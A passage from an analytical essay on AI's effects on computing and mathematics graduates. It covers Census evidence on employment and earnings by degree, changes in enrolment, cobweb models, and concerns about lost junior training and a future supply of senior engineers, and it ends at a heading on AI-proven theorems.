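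Researchers would learn more from individual hiring decisions than from another comparison of occupations exposed to AI. They would need to know when each team began using AI, what it used AI for and how often its members worked in the same place. They would also need records of its vacancies, job offers and new starters, and of whether it replaced each person who left. Meng and Chen recommend measuring AI use before the hiring decision, so that a later change in recruitment can't be mistaken for a reason to adopt AI. They also call for records of training, promotion and why people left. In their University of Warwick announcement, Lambert and Schindler call for detailed workplace data on AI adoption to separate its effects from those of remote work.

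A company could produce much of this evidence by giving a coding agent to randomly chosen teams six months before the others. Suppose junior developers leave both groups at the same rate, and the teams without the agent replace eight of every ten who leave while the teams with it replace five. Both groups would face the same interest rates, taxes and quality of graduates, and the company could compare teams with the same remote-work arrangements. The agent would then have caused the difference of three hires per ten departures, apart from chance differences between the teams.

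## Unemployment, pay and job quality by degree

A computer science graduate who doesn't get a developer's job may keep looking, take a worse-paid job in the same industry, or work in a shop or restaurant. Studies that group people by occupation miss the last group. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper published in September, instead groups people by degree and follows them into whatever jobs they find.

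### The Census study of graduates

The study links university graduation records, which include each person's major, to employment and earnings records. According to Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, it lists 142 majors that each had at least 1,000 graduates between 2018 and 2022. The statistical analysis also includes smaller fields and double majors.

Exposure scores belong to occupations, so the researchers had to build a score for each major. They used the American Community Survey to find out which jobs its recent graduates held before ChatGPT, then averaged the scores of those jobs:

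E = s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + … + sₙβₙ

Here, s is the share of the major's graduates in a job and β is the job's exposure score. If 60 per cent of a major's graduates work in jobs that score 0.7 and 40 per cent work in jobs that score 0.3, the major scores 0.54. The researchers sorted the majors into ten groups by score and kept each major in the same group throughout. Otherwise, computer science might have looked less exposed just because its graduates had taken jobs in shops.

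*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the majors most exposed to AI, and nursing and education among the least exposed.

Orr and colleagues then compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the starting point, to see whether the more exposed majors had lost ground to the less exposed ones. *Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 per cent in the most exposed tenth of majors. Graduates counted as employed if they did any paid work in the quarter after graduation. Employment fell less in some other exposed groups.

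The earnings figure covers only people who were employed for a full quarter (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*), so it doesn't include the earnings lost through the fall in employment. If 80 of every 100 graduates used to find work and 75 do now, and those 75 earn 13 per cent less, the class as a whole earns about 18 per cent less.

Roughly half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors where these graduates work, and the rest came from moves out of well-paid sectors, such as information and professional services, into retail, hotels and restaurants. However, the study classifies people by their employer's industry, so some of those counted in retail may write software for a supermarket chain.

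The Economist found a similar pattern in American universities' surveys of new alumni, which ask whether they are working, unemployed or studying. Between 2022 and 2024, the full-time employment rate fell by 6.6 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of subjects and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth, again a difference of about 5 points. Alumni without a job may be less willing to answer such surveys, but the Census study doesn't rely on survey responses.

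The Census Bureau programme that supplies the records covers only universities that share their data, and employers' wage reports leave out the self-employed. The records therefore don't distinguish a graduate who founds a company or starts a doctorate without a paid post from one who can't find work. If a weak job market has sent more people to graduate school, some of the 5 points reflects further study rather than unemployment. Wage reports also generally omit hours, so part of the 13 per cent may reflect shorter working weeks.

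AI's contribution to this is much less certain. Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group had already begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and the technology industry was cutting back at the time. The gap in outcomes, like the fall in hiring, opened immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for AI to be the whole cause. Hill considers it increasingly likely that AI is adding to graduates' difficulties but thinks its share remains unresolved, which seems right. The 13 per cent, though a good measure of what these graduates lost relative to others, is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect.

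### Where mathematics falls

Mathematics is harder to classify by AI exposure than computer science because its graduates do such varied jobs. *Graduation Disruption* (McClure, 2026) republished the study's scores for individual majors. Applied mathematics, one example it gives, is 1.57 standard deviations above the average major in exposure. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top tenth would begin at about 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so applied mathematics is probably in or near the most exposed group.

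McClure also found that employment fell between 2022 and 2024 in every major more than one standard deviation above the average, including applied mathematics.

A general mathematics degree probably scores lower, because more of its graduates become teachers. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites work by Timmerman that lists "Mathematics and Computer Science-related fields" among those AI may affect most, but such a broad category hides the difference between math teachers and software developers.

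A major's score averages such different jobs that it is a poor guide for a mathematics student who plans to teach. A mathematics student who plans to become a developer faces much the same market as computer science graduates, but may have an advantage if that plan fails, because teaching is a professional job and the usual alternatives for computer science graduates who can't find programming work may not be.

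McClure found that more exposed majors still tended to do worse when the study scored exposure by each occupation's core tasks, by people's actual use of Claude, or by the share of a major's graduates who work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But exposure doesn't explain every case, since employment also fell among graduates in intercultural and international studies, which McClure doesn't consider unduly affected by AI.

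### Why the pay of young developers looks stable

A 13 per cent fall in earnings is compatible with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less. The next table shows how, using an invented example of 100 employed computer science graduates from an earlier class and 100 from a later one.

| Job | Salary | Earlier class | Later class |
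|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at a software company | $80,000 | 80 | 55 |
| Customer support at a software company | $50,000 | 0 | 15 |
| Shop or restaurant work | $35,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Average pay | | $71,000 | $62,000 |

Average pay falls by almost 13 per cent, although no job pays less than before. Half of the loss comes from the ten people who left the software industry, and the other half from the fifteen who stayed but took lower-paid jobs. A researcher who looks only at developers' salaries finds no change, because the people whose pay fell are no longer developers.

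The payroll study also measures base pay, which leaves out bonuses and company shares. These can be a large part of a developer's income at a big technology company. An employer can spend less on beginners without lowering its advertised salary by dropping the signing bonus or offering fewer shares. Wage reports to the government generally include bonuses, so dropping the signing bonus would lower earnings in the Census data but leave base pay unchanged.

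The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but some people's pay for the same job may still have fallen. The Census study has data on industry but not occupation, so it can't distinguish a developer on a lower salary from a graduate who took a support job at the same company.

Other evidence suggests that most computer science graduates still work in computing. The share of young computer science graduates in computer and mathematical occupations fell by less than one percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023–24, according to American Community Survey data in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. The group sees little sign of developers becoming retail managers.

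This is reassuring about young graduates in general but is weaker evidence about the newest ones. Most young graduates in a 2023 or 2024 survey had left university before ChatGPT's release, and many already had jobs in software. If the newest classes made up a fifth of the group and the share of them working in computing fell by 5 percentage points, the share for the whole group would fall by only 1 point.

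### Pay in exposed industries and occupations

Pay has held up well for people who already have jobs. The Dallas Fed found that wages in industries exposed to AI were not falling. After the autumn of 2022, average weekly pay rose by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design, compared with 8.5 per cent in the industries most exposed to AI and 7.5 per cent nationally, according to The Dallas Express' *The New AI Reality*.

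Average pay in computer systems design grew about 9 percentage points more than in the country as a whole. Employing fewer beginners would raise the average even if nobody's pay changed, but probably not by that much. In the earlier example of 80 veterans on $110,000 and 20 beginners on $60,000, cutting a fifth of the beginners raises average pay by only 1.7 per cent. Experienced workers' pay has therefore very likely risen relative to other workers' pay.

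In the Dallas Fed analysis, Davis argues that the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners in the same occupation, is growing in occupations exposed to AI. Davis's explanation is that AI can cheaply supply the codified knowledge graduates have, but not the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. If this is correct, a computing career may be becoming more valuable for those who get in while the chance of getting in falls, so students can't judge their prospects from the career's value alone.

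Evidence on all occupations is less favourable to workers exposed to AI. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes research on individuals' wages, which found that wage growth slowed more after 2022 in exposed occupations. By 2026, full exposure was estimated to lower wages by roughly 8 per cent (an effect of −0.086) compared with no exposure. By that estimate, someone in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.8 would have lost about 4 per cent relative to someone in one that scores 0.3.

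Graduates are more likely than others to work in occupations exposed to AI. The researchers calculate that this accounts for about 28 per cent of the fall since 2022 in the college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over people without a degree. They describe the result as noncausal, because something other than AI may have hurt those occupations.

Differences in what the findings measure explain part of the apparent conflict between them. The Dallas Fed's figures are for industries, so they include everyone who works in a computer systems design office, from engineers to receptionists. The wage premium research covers occupations throughout the economy, including many white-collar jobs in which demand for experienced people may not be growing. Wages can also grow more slowly than elsewhere without falling.

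### Unemployment and underemployment by major

Much of the public alarm about computing degrees comes from a New York Fed chart that put 2023 unemployment among recent graduates at 7.5 per cent in computer engineering and 6.1 per cent in computer science. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticises the chart mainly for basing each estimate on very few people.

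The 95 per cent confidence interval for the computer engineering unemployment rate runs from 4 to 11 per cent, about as wide as a simple random sample of 220 people would give. A rate of 4 per cent would mean an excellent job market, while 11 per cent would be as bad as the worst months of the Great Recession. The interval for physics is wider, from 2 to 12 per cent. So we can't conclude from the chart that computer engineers do worse than computer scientists, or that either group does worse than physicists.

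Across the six majors that the survey groups as computer and information sciences, unemployment among recent graduates rose from just under 4 per cent in 2022 to just under 6 per cent in 2023. Even so, 90 per cent of these graduates had jobs in 2023, a higher share than in any year of the decade before the pandemic. The Economic Innovation Group concluded that the job market had weakened from an unusually strong position but had not collapsed. That was a fair reading of 2023, but 2023 was only the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

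The New York Fed's latest table by major, published in February 2026, uses data from 2024. It does not cover 2025 or 2026, when coding agents became much more capable. The bank usually updates the table each February, so the figures for 2025 should appear in early 2027.

Unlike the table's unemployment and underemployment rates, its pay figures include only full-time workers whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Computer science graduates who can find only part-time work therefore don't lower them. Early-career pay is the median for people aged 22 to 27, and mid-career pay is the median for those aged 35 to 45. The mid-career group graduated long before ChatGPT, so its median pay is not a forecast of what today's graduates will earn at 40.

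McClure combined the New York Fed's early-career pay figures for 2024 with the exposure scores and found that computing majors still earned well compared with most others. This is consistent with the Census results, which measure changes in pay rather than pay levels. For example, a graduate who expected $80,000 a year but earns 13 per cent less makes $69,600, which may still be more than a graduate in another field earns.

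Up to 2023, the majors most exposed to AI did not consistently have the highest unemployment. Employ America reports that some had lower rates than before the pandemic. The Census study's findings probably differ largely because it uses later data, focuses on recent graduates, and covers a wider range of poor outcomes.

A high unemployment rate need not mean that a degree leads to worse jobs. Graduates with good prospects may hold out for a suitable offer, while those with poor prospects may take the first job available or stop looking. Suppose that 7 per cent of one major's graduates are unemployed and 15 per cent of those with jobs are underemployed, while the figures for another major are 3 per cent and 45 per cent. Out of 100 graduates in the labour force, about 79 from the first major would have graduate jobs, compared with 53 from the second.

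Computing and mathematics have traditionally resembled the first major. Strada Education Foundation's *Talent Disrupted* (2024) found very low underemployment among graduates in computer science, engineering and mathematics, and higher rates in life sciences such as biology. The move into shop and restaurant jobs in the Census data would mean higher underemployment, the measure on which these degrees used to do best.

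Such a change barely shows in figures for all graduates. The New York Fed put recent graduates' unemployment at about 5.7 per cent and their underemployment at 41.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Gioino reports rates of 5.6 and 42 per cent for the second quarter. Underemployment on this scale is not new. EPI notes that as recently as 2017, young graduates were more likely than they are today to work in jobs that don't need a degree.

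The underemployment rate also depends on a cutoff. The New York Fed treats a job as a graduate job if at least half of the people who do it say that it requires a bachelor's degree. If that share fell from 51 to 49 per cent, every graduate in the job would go from being counted as well matched to being counted as underemployed.

### How long a bad start lasts

A 13 per cent loss in the first job matters much more if it persists. In the Census study, the gaps in employment and earnings shrink in the years after graduation. People who entered the labour market after ChatGPT's release also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved to a better one. But graduates of the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of the data, and the classes since 2023 have had little time to recover.

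Earlier recessions are the best available guide to what happens next. *Entry Labor Market Conditions, Field of Study, and Career Success* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2014) studied Americans who graduated between 1974 and 2011. Graduating into a large recession reduced earnings by roughly 10 per cent in the first year. Hourly pay fell by only about 4 per cent, and much of the remaining loss came from difficulty finding work, especially full-time work. For these graduates, the losses mostly faded over about the first five years of their careers.

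The Census result is therefore at least as large as the effect of a severe recession. However, the recession estimate includes people who were out of work for part of the year, while the Census figure covers only people employed for a full quarter.

The total loss depends heavily on how quickly pay recovers. For a graduate who would otherwise earn $80,000 every year, a 13 per cent loss that shrinks evenly to nothing over five years adds up to about $31,000. If it takes ten years to disappear, the total is about $57,000. If it never shrinks, the total reaches $104,000 after ten years and continues to grow.

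The comparison with recessions may be too optimistic. Altonji and colleagues found that graduates in high-earning majors lost significantly less than others when they graduated into a bad economy. Demand for their skills from a range of employers may have protected them. Since 2022, however, high-earning majors such as computer science have been among those that lost most.

A company that stopped recruiting during the 2009 recession needed junior staff again a few years later, and people who had missed out could apply. If AI now does the work that the company used to give to juniors, a recovery in sales will not bring those jobs back. A graduate who spends three years working in a shop will also have missed three years of practice, which will reduce their pay more if the premium for experience is rising. If instead interest rates and the end of the technology boom caused most of the damage,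 the losses should fade much as they did after earlier slumps. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

Computing graduates' pay has tended to grow well once they are established. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, linked survey answers to long records of individuals' earnings. It found that the earnings of computer science and engineering graduates grew at least as fast as those of graduates in fields such as the humanities, education and psychology. Earlier research by Deming and Noray had found that these technical graduates' pay fell relative to other graduates' as they aged, but it compared people from different generations. If each new generation of programmers starts on higher pay than the last, older programmers seem to have fallen behind even when their pay has risen steadily.

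The finding describes averages for a major and mostly concerns people who began their careers before generative AI. It suggests that computing graduates who enter the field late could still get good raises, but it doesn't suggest that those who never enter it will catch up.

Job quality seems to recover more slowly than pay usually does after a recession. Gioino cites an analysis by Strada and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52 per cent of graduates were underemployed within a year of leaving university and 45 per cent a decade later. These need not be the same people, since some move into graduate jobs while others move out of them. But the small difference means that time alone does not bring most underemployed graduates into graduate jobs.

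Work experience before graduation may help people avoid underemployment. Strada Education Foundation found that the odds of underemployment were 48.5 per cent lower for graduates who had done at least one internship, after allowing for gender, race and type of university. The risk falls by less than the odds do. If 40 per cent of graduates without an internship are underemployed, the figure implies a rate of about 26 per cent for those with one. Part of the difference probably arises because employers give internships to the applicants they would most like to hire later. Companies that want fewer juniors may well also offer fewer internships.

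## How falling enrolment and lost junior work change the supply of experts

In response to the weak market for beginners, fewer students are choosing computing and companies are giving fewer beginners the simple work programmers used to learn from. Both changes will take years to reduce the number of experts. A student who decided against studying computer science in autumn 2026 would otherwise have graduated in about 2030 and might have become a senior engineer around 2035.

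### The rise and fall of computing enrolment

Computing grew very quickly at American universities for a decade, while mathematics grew slowly. The table shows how many degrees they awarded in each field, according to *STEM Talent*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

| Degree | Computing, 2014 | Computing, 2024 | Mathematics and statistics, 2014 | Mathematics and statistics, 2024 |
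|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 56,055 | 121,836 | 22,142 | 24,334 |
| Master's | 24,635 | 90,655 | 7,678 | 12,386 |
| Doctorate | 1,988 | 2,982 | 1,874 | 2,093 |

Employers would have needed more than twice as many openings for new bachelor's graduates in 2024 as in 2014 to give both computing classes the same chances. The growth in graduates probably makes the present weakness in the job market worse, but it doesn't explain when that weakness began. The number of computing bachelor's degrees had already been growing by 7 to 12 per cent a year for a decade, according to NCES (2022), the statistics office of the US Department of Education, and growth slowed after 2021.

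Computing enrolment fell sharply in autumn 2026, by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). It fell even though total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent and enrolment in health programmes at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 per cent. These figures are preliminary, and the final ones are due in January 2027.

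This was the second year of decline. In autumn 2025, the National Student Clearinghouse had reported falls at every level of study, with the largest, 14 per cent, among graduate students. Computer science programmes at four-year colleges, which are only part of the field, grew from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then shrank by 11 per cent in a year, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

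A 12 per cent fall in total enrolment in a single year implies a much larger change in what students choose. Suppose a department has four classes of 100 students each. If one class graduates and only 87 new students replace it, total enrolment falls by about 3 per cent. For the total to fall by 12 per cent, the new class would have to shrink to 52, or many existing students would have to switch to other subjects.

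In 2025, CRA, an association of computing research departments, found that the number of new computer science majors had fallen by 12.9 per cent and total enrolment by 4.1 per cent across 83 departments. Some colleges have since seen a much steeper drop. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch counted 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

AI is only one reason for the decline. At graduate level, Michigan Public (2026) also blames federal policies that disrupted student visas and research funding. According to NCSES figures, the number of foreign students taking science and engineering master's degrees fell by 24 per cent between 2024 and 2025, after more than doubling since 2020. But the number taking bachelor's degrees hardly changed, so visa problems probably explain little of the undergraduate decline in 2025.

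*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by the Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith, reports that Texas state records suggest AI has led some students to change what they study, but it doesn't say how many. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that students nationwide are moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related programmes rather than leaving science and technology altogether. This may hurt mathematics students who want to work in data science, because more graduates of specialised data programmes will apply for the same jobs.

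Falling enrolment will bring little relief to students who are about to graduate. The departments in CRA's survey awarded a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025, 12.8 per cent more than the year before, because students who enrolled during the post-pandemic boom were finishing. At a few universities, the number of degrees is already falling. Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 per cent. But even if the national number of computing bachelor's degrees fell by 12 per cent from its 2024 level, it would still be about 107,000, slightly more than in 2020–21.

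### The cobweb model

Smaller classes could eventually make graduates scarce and raise their pay. The economist Richard Freeman used a similar cycle to explain booms and busts among engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In his model, students choose a subject based on what its graduates earn now, but they reach the job market about four years later. Low pay leads to small classes, which lead to high pay, which attracts too many students and pushes pay down again. The path of pay and graduate numbers looks like a cobweb on a supply and demand diagram.

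Let w be the percentage gap between starting pay and its long-run level. Suppose that employers hire 1 per cent fewer graduates when pay rises by 1 per cent, and that the class graduating four years after such a rise is 0.8 per cent larger. Pay adjusts until employers want to hire the whole class, so

w(t) = −0.8 × w(t − 4)

If pay is 10 per cent below its long-run level, the class that graduates four years later is 8 per cent smaller than normal. Employers compete for these graduates and push pay to 8 per cent above the long-run level. That attracts a class 6.4 per cent larger than normal, and pay drops to 6.4 per cent below the long-run level. The swings get smaller because students respond less strongly to pay than employers do. If students responded more strongly than employers, each swing would be larger than the last.

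The model seems to advise students to enter a field when everyone else is leaving it. But the rebound depends on demand returning to normal. Let D be the percentage change in the number of graduates employers would hire at the original level of pay. Then

w(t) = D(t) − 0.8 × w(t − 4)

The table shows starting pay, compared with its original level, after three kinds of fall in demand.

| Years after the first fall | Demand falls by 10% and has recovered four years later | Demand falls by 10% and stays there | Demand falls by another 10% of its original level every four years |
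|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | −10% | −10% |
| 4 | +8% | −2% | −12% |
| 8 | −6.4% | −8.4% | −20.4% |
| 12 | +5.1% | −3.3% | −23.7% |

When demand stays low, pay partly recovers but settles 5 to 6 per cent below its old level. When demand keeps falling, pay doesn't recover. Smaller classes only slow its decline, which would have reached 40 per cent by year 12 if students had ignored it. Computing graduates will face this continuing decline if AI takes over more of the work each year.

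### Students who look ahead

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) that students are less short-sighted than Freeman assumed. In their model, students consider their expected earnings over a whole career. A student who sees classes shrinking can predict that graduates will be scarce, and may enrol even though starting pay is low. If enough students do this, classes shrink less and the regular swings disappear. Ryoo and Rosen found that engineering enrolment responded strongly to career prospects and that students seemed to take some account of future demand. Booms and busts can still occur in their model, but they come from changes in demand that students could not foresee.

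The number of bachelor's degrees in computing has already fallen sharply twice, according to NCES figures. It peaked at 42,337 in 1985–86 and fell by 42 per cent over the next ten years. It peaked again at 59,488 in 2003–04, well after the dot-com crash of 2000. It then fell by 36 per cent to 37,992 in 2008–09, and did not pass the 2003–04 peak until 2014–15.

The late second peak shows the delay that Freeman described, because students who enrolled during the boom were still graduating after it ended. Otherwise the record fits his model poorly. With a four-year delay, peaks should come about every eight years, but these two were 18 years apart. In the early 1990s, the number of degrees stayed between 24,500 and 25,000 for five years, and rose quickly only when the internet created new demand. This looks more like Ryoo and Rosen's account, although the number of degrees also depends on how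 many places universities offer.

The dot-com bust drove away women in particular. Between 2003–04 and 2008–09, the number of bachelor's degrees in computing fell by 55 per cent among women and 30 per cent among men. Women did not pass their old level until 2017–18, four years after men. Something similar may be starting now, since the number of women studying computer science in CRA's departments fell by 6 per cent in 2025, faster than total enrolment.

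A student who starts a computing degree now will probably compete with fewer fellow graduates in 2030. Whether that leads to better pay depends mostly on what employers want by then.

### Why companies paid beginners to learn

Computing graduates still need practice on the job before they become experts. Companies used to provide it because beginners did simple, useful tasks, such as fixing small bugs, while they learned.

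In the earlier example, a junior did work worth $70,000 a year and took up $20,000 of a senior's time, so the company could pay the junior up to $50,000. If AI can do the same simple work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, which just covers the senior's time. If the company still paid the junior $50,000 a year, it would be paying purely for training.

The training would cost $150,000 over three years. The company might still pay for it if it could earn the money back later, but a trained engineer can leave for a rival. If rivals pay the full $200,000 a year that the engineer is now worth, the company recovers nothing. If it can keep the engineer for $160,000 a year, it needs almost four years to recover the cost. Juniors can't easily pay for the training themselves, since few can afford to work for three years without a salary.

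Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo study this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). In their model, an expert has knowledge that a novice wants but can't afford to buy. The novice does simple work for low wages in exchange. No contract can stop a fully trained novice from leaving, so the expert passes on the knowledge gradually to keep the novice working.

Novices can pay for their training only with their work, and AI makes that work less valuable. AI can also make trained people more productive, which gives novices more reason to accept a long apprenticeship. In the model, training survives if AI helps experts enough to make up for the lost value of novices' work. If it doesn't, training can collapse even where its benefits would have exceeded its cost, because novices have no other way to pay for it.

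*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Enrique Ide, 2025) models an economy in which young people learn by working with experienced staff and later pass their skills on. If AI allows experienced staff to do entry-level tasks without juniors, output rises immediately. But the young people who miss out on this training become less skilled seniors with less to teach the next generation, so long-run growth can suffer. The market doesn't prevent this because employers have little reason to consider people who will start work decades later.

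Ide also considers AI assistants that give people expert knowledge they never gained through practice. Such assistants can offset part of the damage, but they may also give young workers less reason to learn by doing. For example, a junior who can ask an assistant why a server crashed may not work it out alone.

These models show how decisions that make sense for each company can leave an industry short of skills, but they do not show that this is already happening. They also assume that experienced people will remain valuable. If AI could also do the experts' work, an industry would lose much less by training fewer of them.

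### Codified and tacit knowledge

Much of what a new graduate knows is codified knowledge. A student can learn from a textbook how a database handles two people changing the same record. An engineer who has run a company's database for ten years also has tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which harmless-looking change is likely to bring the system down. Language models learn mainly from text, so they can probably replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge.

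Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this idea by scoring each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score is based on the formal education a job requires and on subjects and activities that people learn in class, such as mathematics, law and data analysis. The tacit score is based on required work experience and on-the-job training, and on things people learn by practice, such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching others.

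The link between codified knowledge and slower employment growth among young people no longer holds after controlling for education. But employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that scored high on tacit knowledge, even with the same control. The evidence that tacit knowledge protects experienced workers is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that codified knowledge harms beginners, though neither result proves that AI is the cause.

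The researchers count mathematics as codified, but their score describes what an occupation requires, and mathematics graduates can move into work that also depends on experience. A beginning actuary mostly applies methods from the exams, while an experienced one also has to judge when those methods will give a client misleading results.

### Is the experience premium rising?

Using wage data for 205 occupations, Davis argues in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that the experience premium is rising in occupations exposed to AI. In the median occupation, experienced workers earned 40 per cent more than beginners. The premium was below 10 per cent for jobs such as fast-food cook and ticket agent, and above 100 per cent for lawyers and credit analysts.

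On average, wages since 2022 had grown no faster or slower in occupations more exposed to AI, but the relationship varied with the experience premium. The next table shows the difference in wage growth associated with one standard deviation more AI exposure.

| Occupation's experience premium | Difference in wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 |
| At the 90th percentile of occupations | +0.20 |

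The estimate changes from negative to positive at a premium of roughly 50 per cent. The data support Davis's claim only indirectly, because they don't show how the premium changed. Faster wage growth in a high-premium occupation could have gone to its beginners as well as its veterans.

The ADP payroll records, which separate workers by age, only weakly support the idea. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates across ages and levels of AI exposure. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, perhaps because firms had stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, although the gap later narrowed. But among new hires, starting pay in exposed jobs rose slightly faster for older workers, as Davis's theory predicts.

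So far, experience has protected people's jobs much more than it has raised their base pay. The premium for experience may still be rising through bonuses and company shares, which the payroll figures exclude.

### What junior and senior engineers report

Interviews can show how beginners lose practice, which employment records can't. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026: eight students or recent graduates preparing for software jobs, and six engineers with at least six years' experience. They concluded that seniors are using AI to complete work they would once have passed to juniors.

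Yu and Moon argue that beginners no longer go through the struggle that used to make people good engineers. They draw on Manu Kapur's education experiments, in which students who first tried and failed to solve an unfamiliar problem understood the subject better than those who received the explanation first. A junior who spends two days on a bug may learn how the whole program fits together, but may learn only how to fix that bug if AI gives them the answer in two minutes.

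The problem begins at university, before the first job. Yu and Moon report that AI use has become so normal in classes that students find it hard to opt out. A student who works without AI may learn more, but has to compete with classmates who finish sooner. Yu and Moon also found that seniors and juniors see the situation differently, which makes it harder for either group to correct it.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The participants decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result, and cared less about the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

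That rule is sensible, but it works only for people who already know enough to judge the answer. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a paradox in which AI makes learning shallower just as employers begin to expect beginners to have the judgement that comes from studying a subject in depth. The interviewees felt more capable with AI but less sure that the results were their own work. Some protected their skills by asking the AI for explanations, refusing code they didn't understand and practising without AI.

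These two studies are limited evidence. Both recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and neither tested participants' skills or compared them with similar beginners who didn't use AI. The Korean juniors had not yet started work, so they could not describe a junior job from experience. The Brazilian juniors all had jobs, so that study leaves out people whom AI may have kept from getting one. South Korea may be an extreme case, since Yu and Moon cite figures showing that its workers use AI at almost twice the American rate. The interviews make it plausible that beginners are learning less, but they can't show how much less, or whether AI helps them learn other things faster.

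### Will senior engineers become scarce?

If fewer people study computing and fewer juniors get training, companies might later run short of experienced engineers. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand for technical talent could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates. Neumont sells computing degrees, so Reed has an interest in predicting a shortage, but his argument is still worth testing.

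Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, who become seniors after five years and then work for another 25. It has 2,500 seniors. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year, the number of seniors stays the same for five years. After ten years, five smaller classes have become senior and the total is 4 per cent lower. The full 20 per cent shortfall takes 30 years to develop. Poorer training could make the shortage worse without further reducing the number of seniors, but the shortage would still build up slowly.

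AI is improving much faster than that. A shortage will develop only if companies still need about as many senior engineers in the late 2030s as they do now, and AI may well be able to do most of their work by then. But predictions of how soon this will happen can be too confident. *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience* (Munis, 2026) reports that early in 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said the job title "software engineer" could be extinct by the end of the year. In October, companies were still advertising for software developers, and most of the recent growth was in senior positions.

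Companies also have ways to avoid a shortage. They can persuade older engineers to retire later, recruit abroad or use AI to train beginners faster. Some may hire more juniors now, hoping for an advantage later. IBM announced in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring, including software developers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, predicted that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that had "doubled down on entry-level hiring". But few companies may follow IBM, because they could save the cost of training and then recruit the people IBM has trained. Davis expects AI to make on-the-job training uneconomic in the short run, but doesn't think companies can exclude beginners permanently.

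If a shortage of experts develops, employers would have to pay more for trained people, which would benefit graduates who do get junior jobs. If AI learns to do senior work first, there will be no shortage, and those graduates' experience may lose much of its value. The theory of lost training is therefore a reason to value a first job that teaches a lot, but a weak reason to expect high pay at 40.

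Better evidence may come in 2028, when many of the juniors hired in 2023, as the slowdown in jobs exposed to AI was beginning, will have five years' experience. If companies are then short of people ready for senior work, they should be offering this group unusually large raises. If the group is small but its pay stays flat, AI is probably filling the gap, or companies need fewer seniors.

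## Jobs in mathematical research when AI proves theorems

A small share of mathematics graduates earn a doctorate and go into research, where they have mainly produced new theorems. In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems in large numbers. The demand formula for software is little help in working out how this affects jobs, because universities don't sell theorems and can't attract customers by lowering prices.

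### Who pays for research mathematicians

Universities employ mathematicians largely to teach, and pay them from tuition fees, public money and endowments (invested donations). Research grants fund many postdocs, who hold fixed-term research jobs after their doctorate. A department that uses AI to prove three times as many theorems earns no extra money from them and has the same number of calculus students, so it has no reason to hire more staff.

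The same arrangement partly protects professors, since a university that got all its theorems from AI would still need people to teach. Postdocs paid from research funds have less protection. But teaching jobs depend on enrolment, and because computing students also take mathematics courses, the 12 per cent fall in computing enrolment may reduce the need for mathematics teachers.

If universities do cut posts, newcomers will bear most of the loss. About 28,000 people with mathematics doctorates worked in American universities in 2023. If each stayed for 30 years, about 930 would leave every year, while universities award roughly 2,100 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. Universities could shrink this workforce by a tenth over five years without dismissing anyone, by leaving 560 vacated posts unfilled each year. Openings would then fall by 60 per cent. Postdocs turn over much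 faster, so the calculation is a guide only to permanent posts.

### What AI proved in 2026

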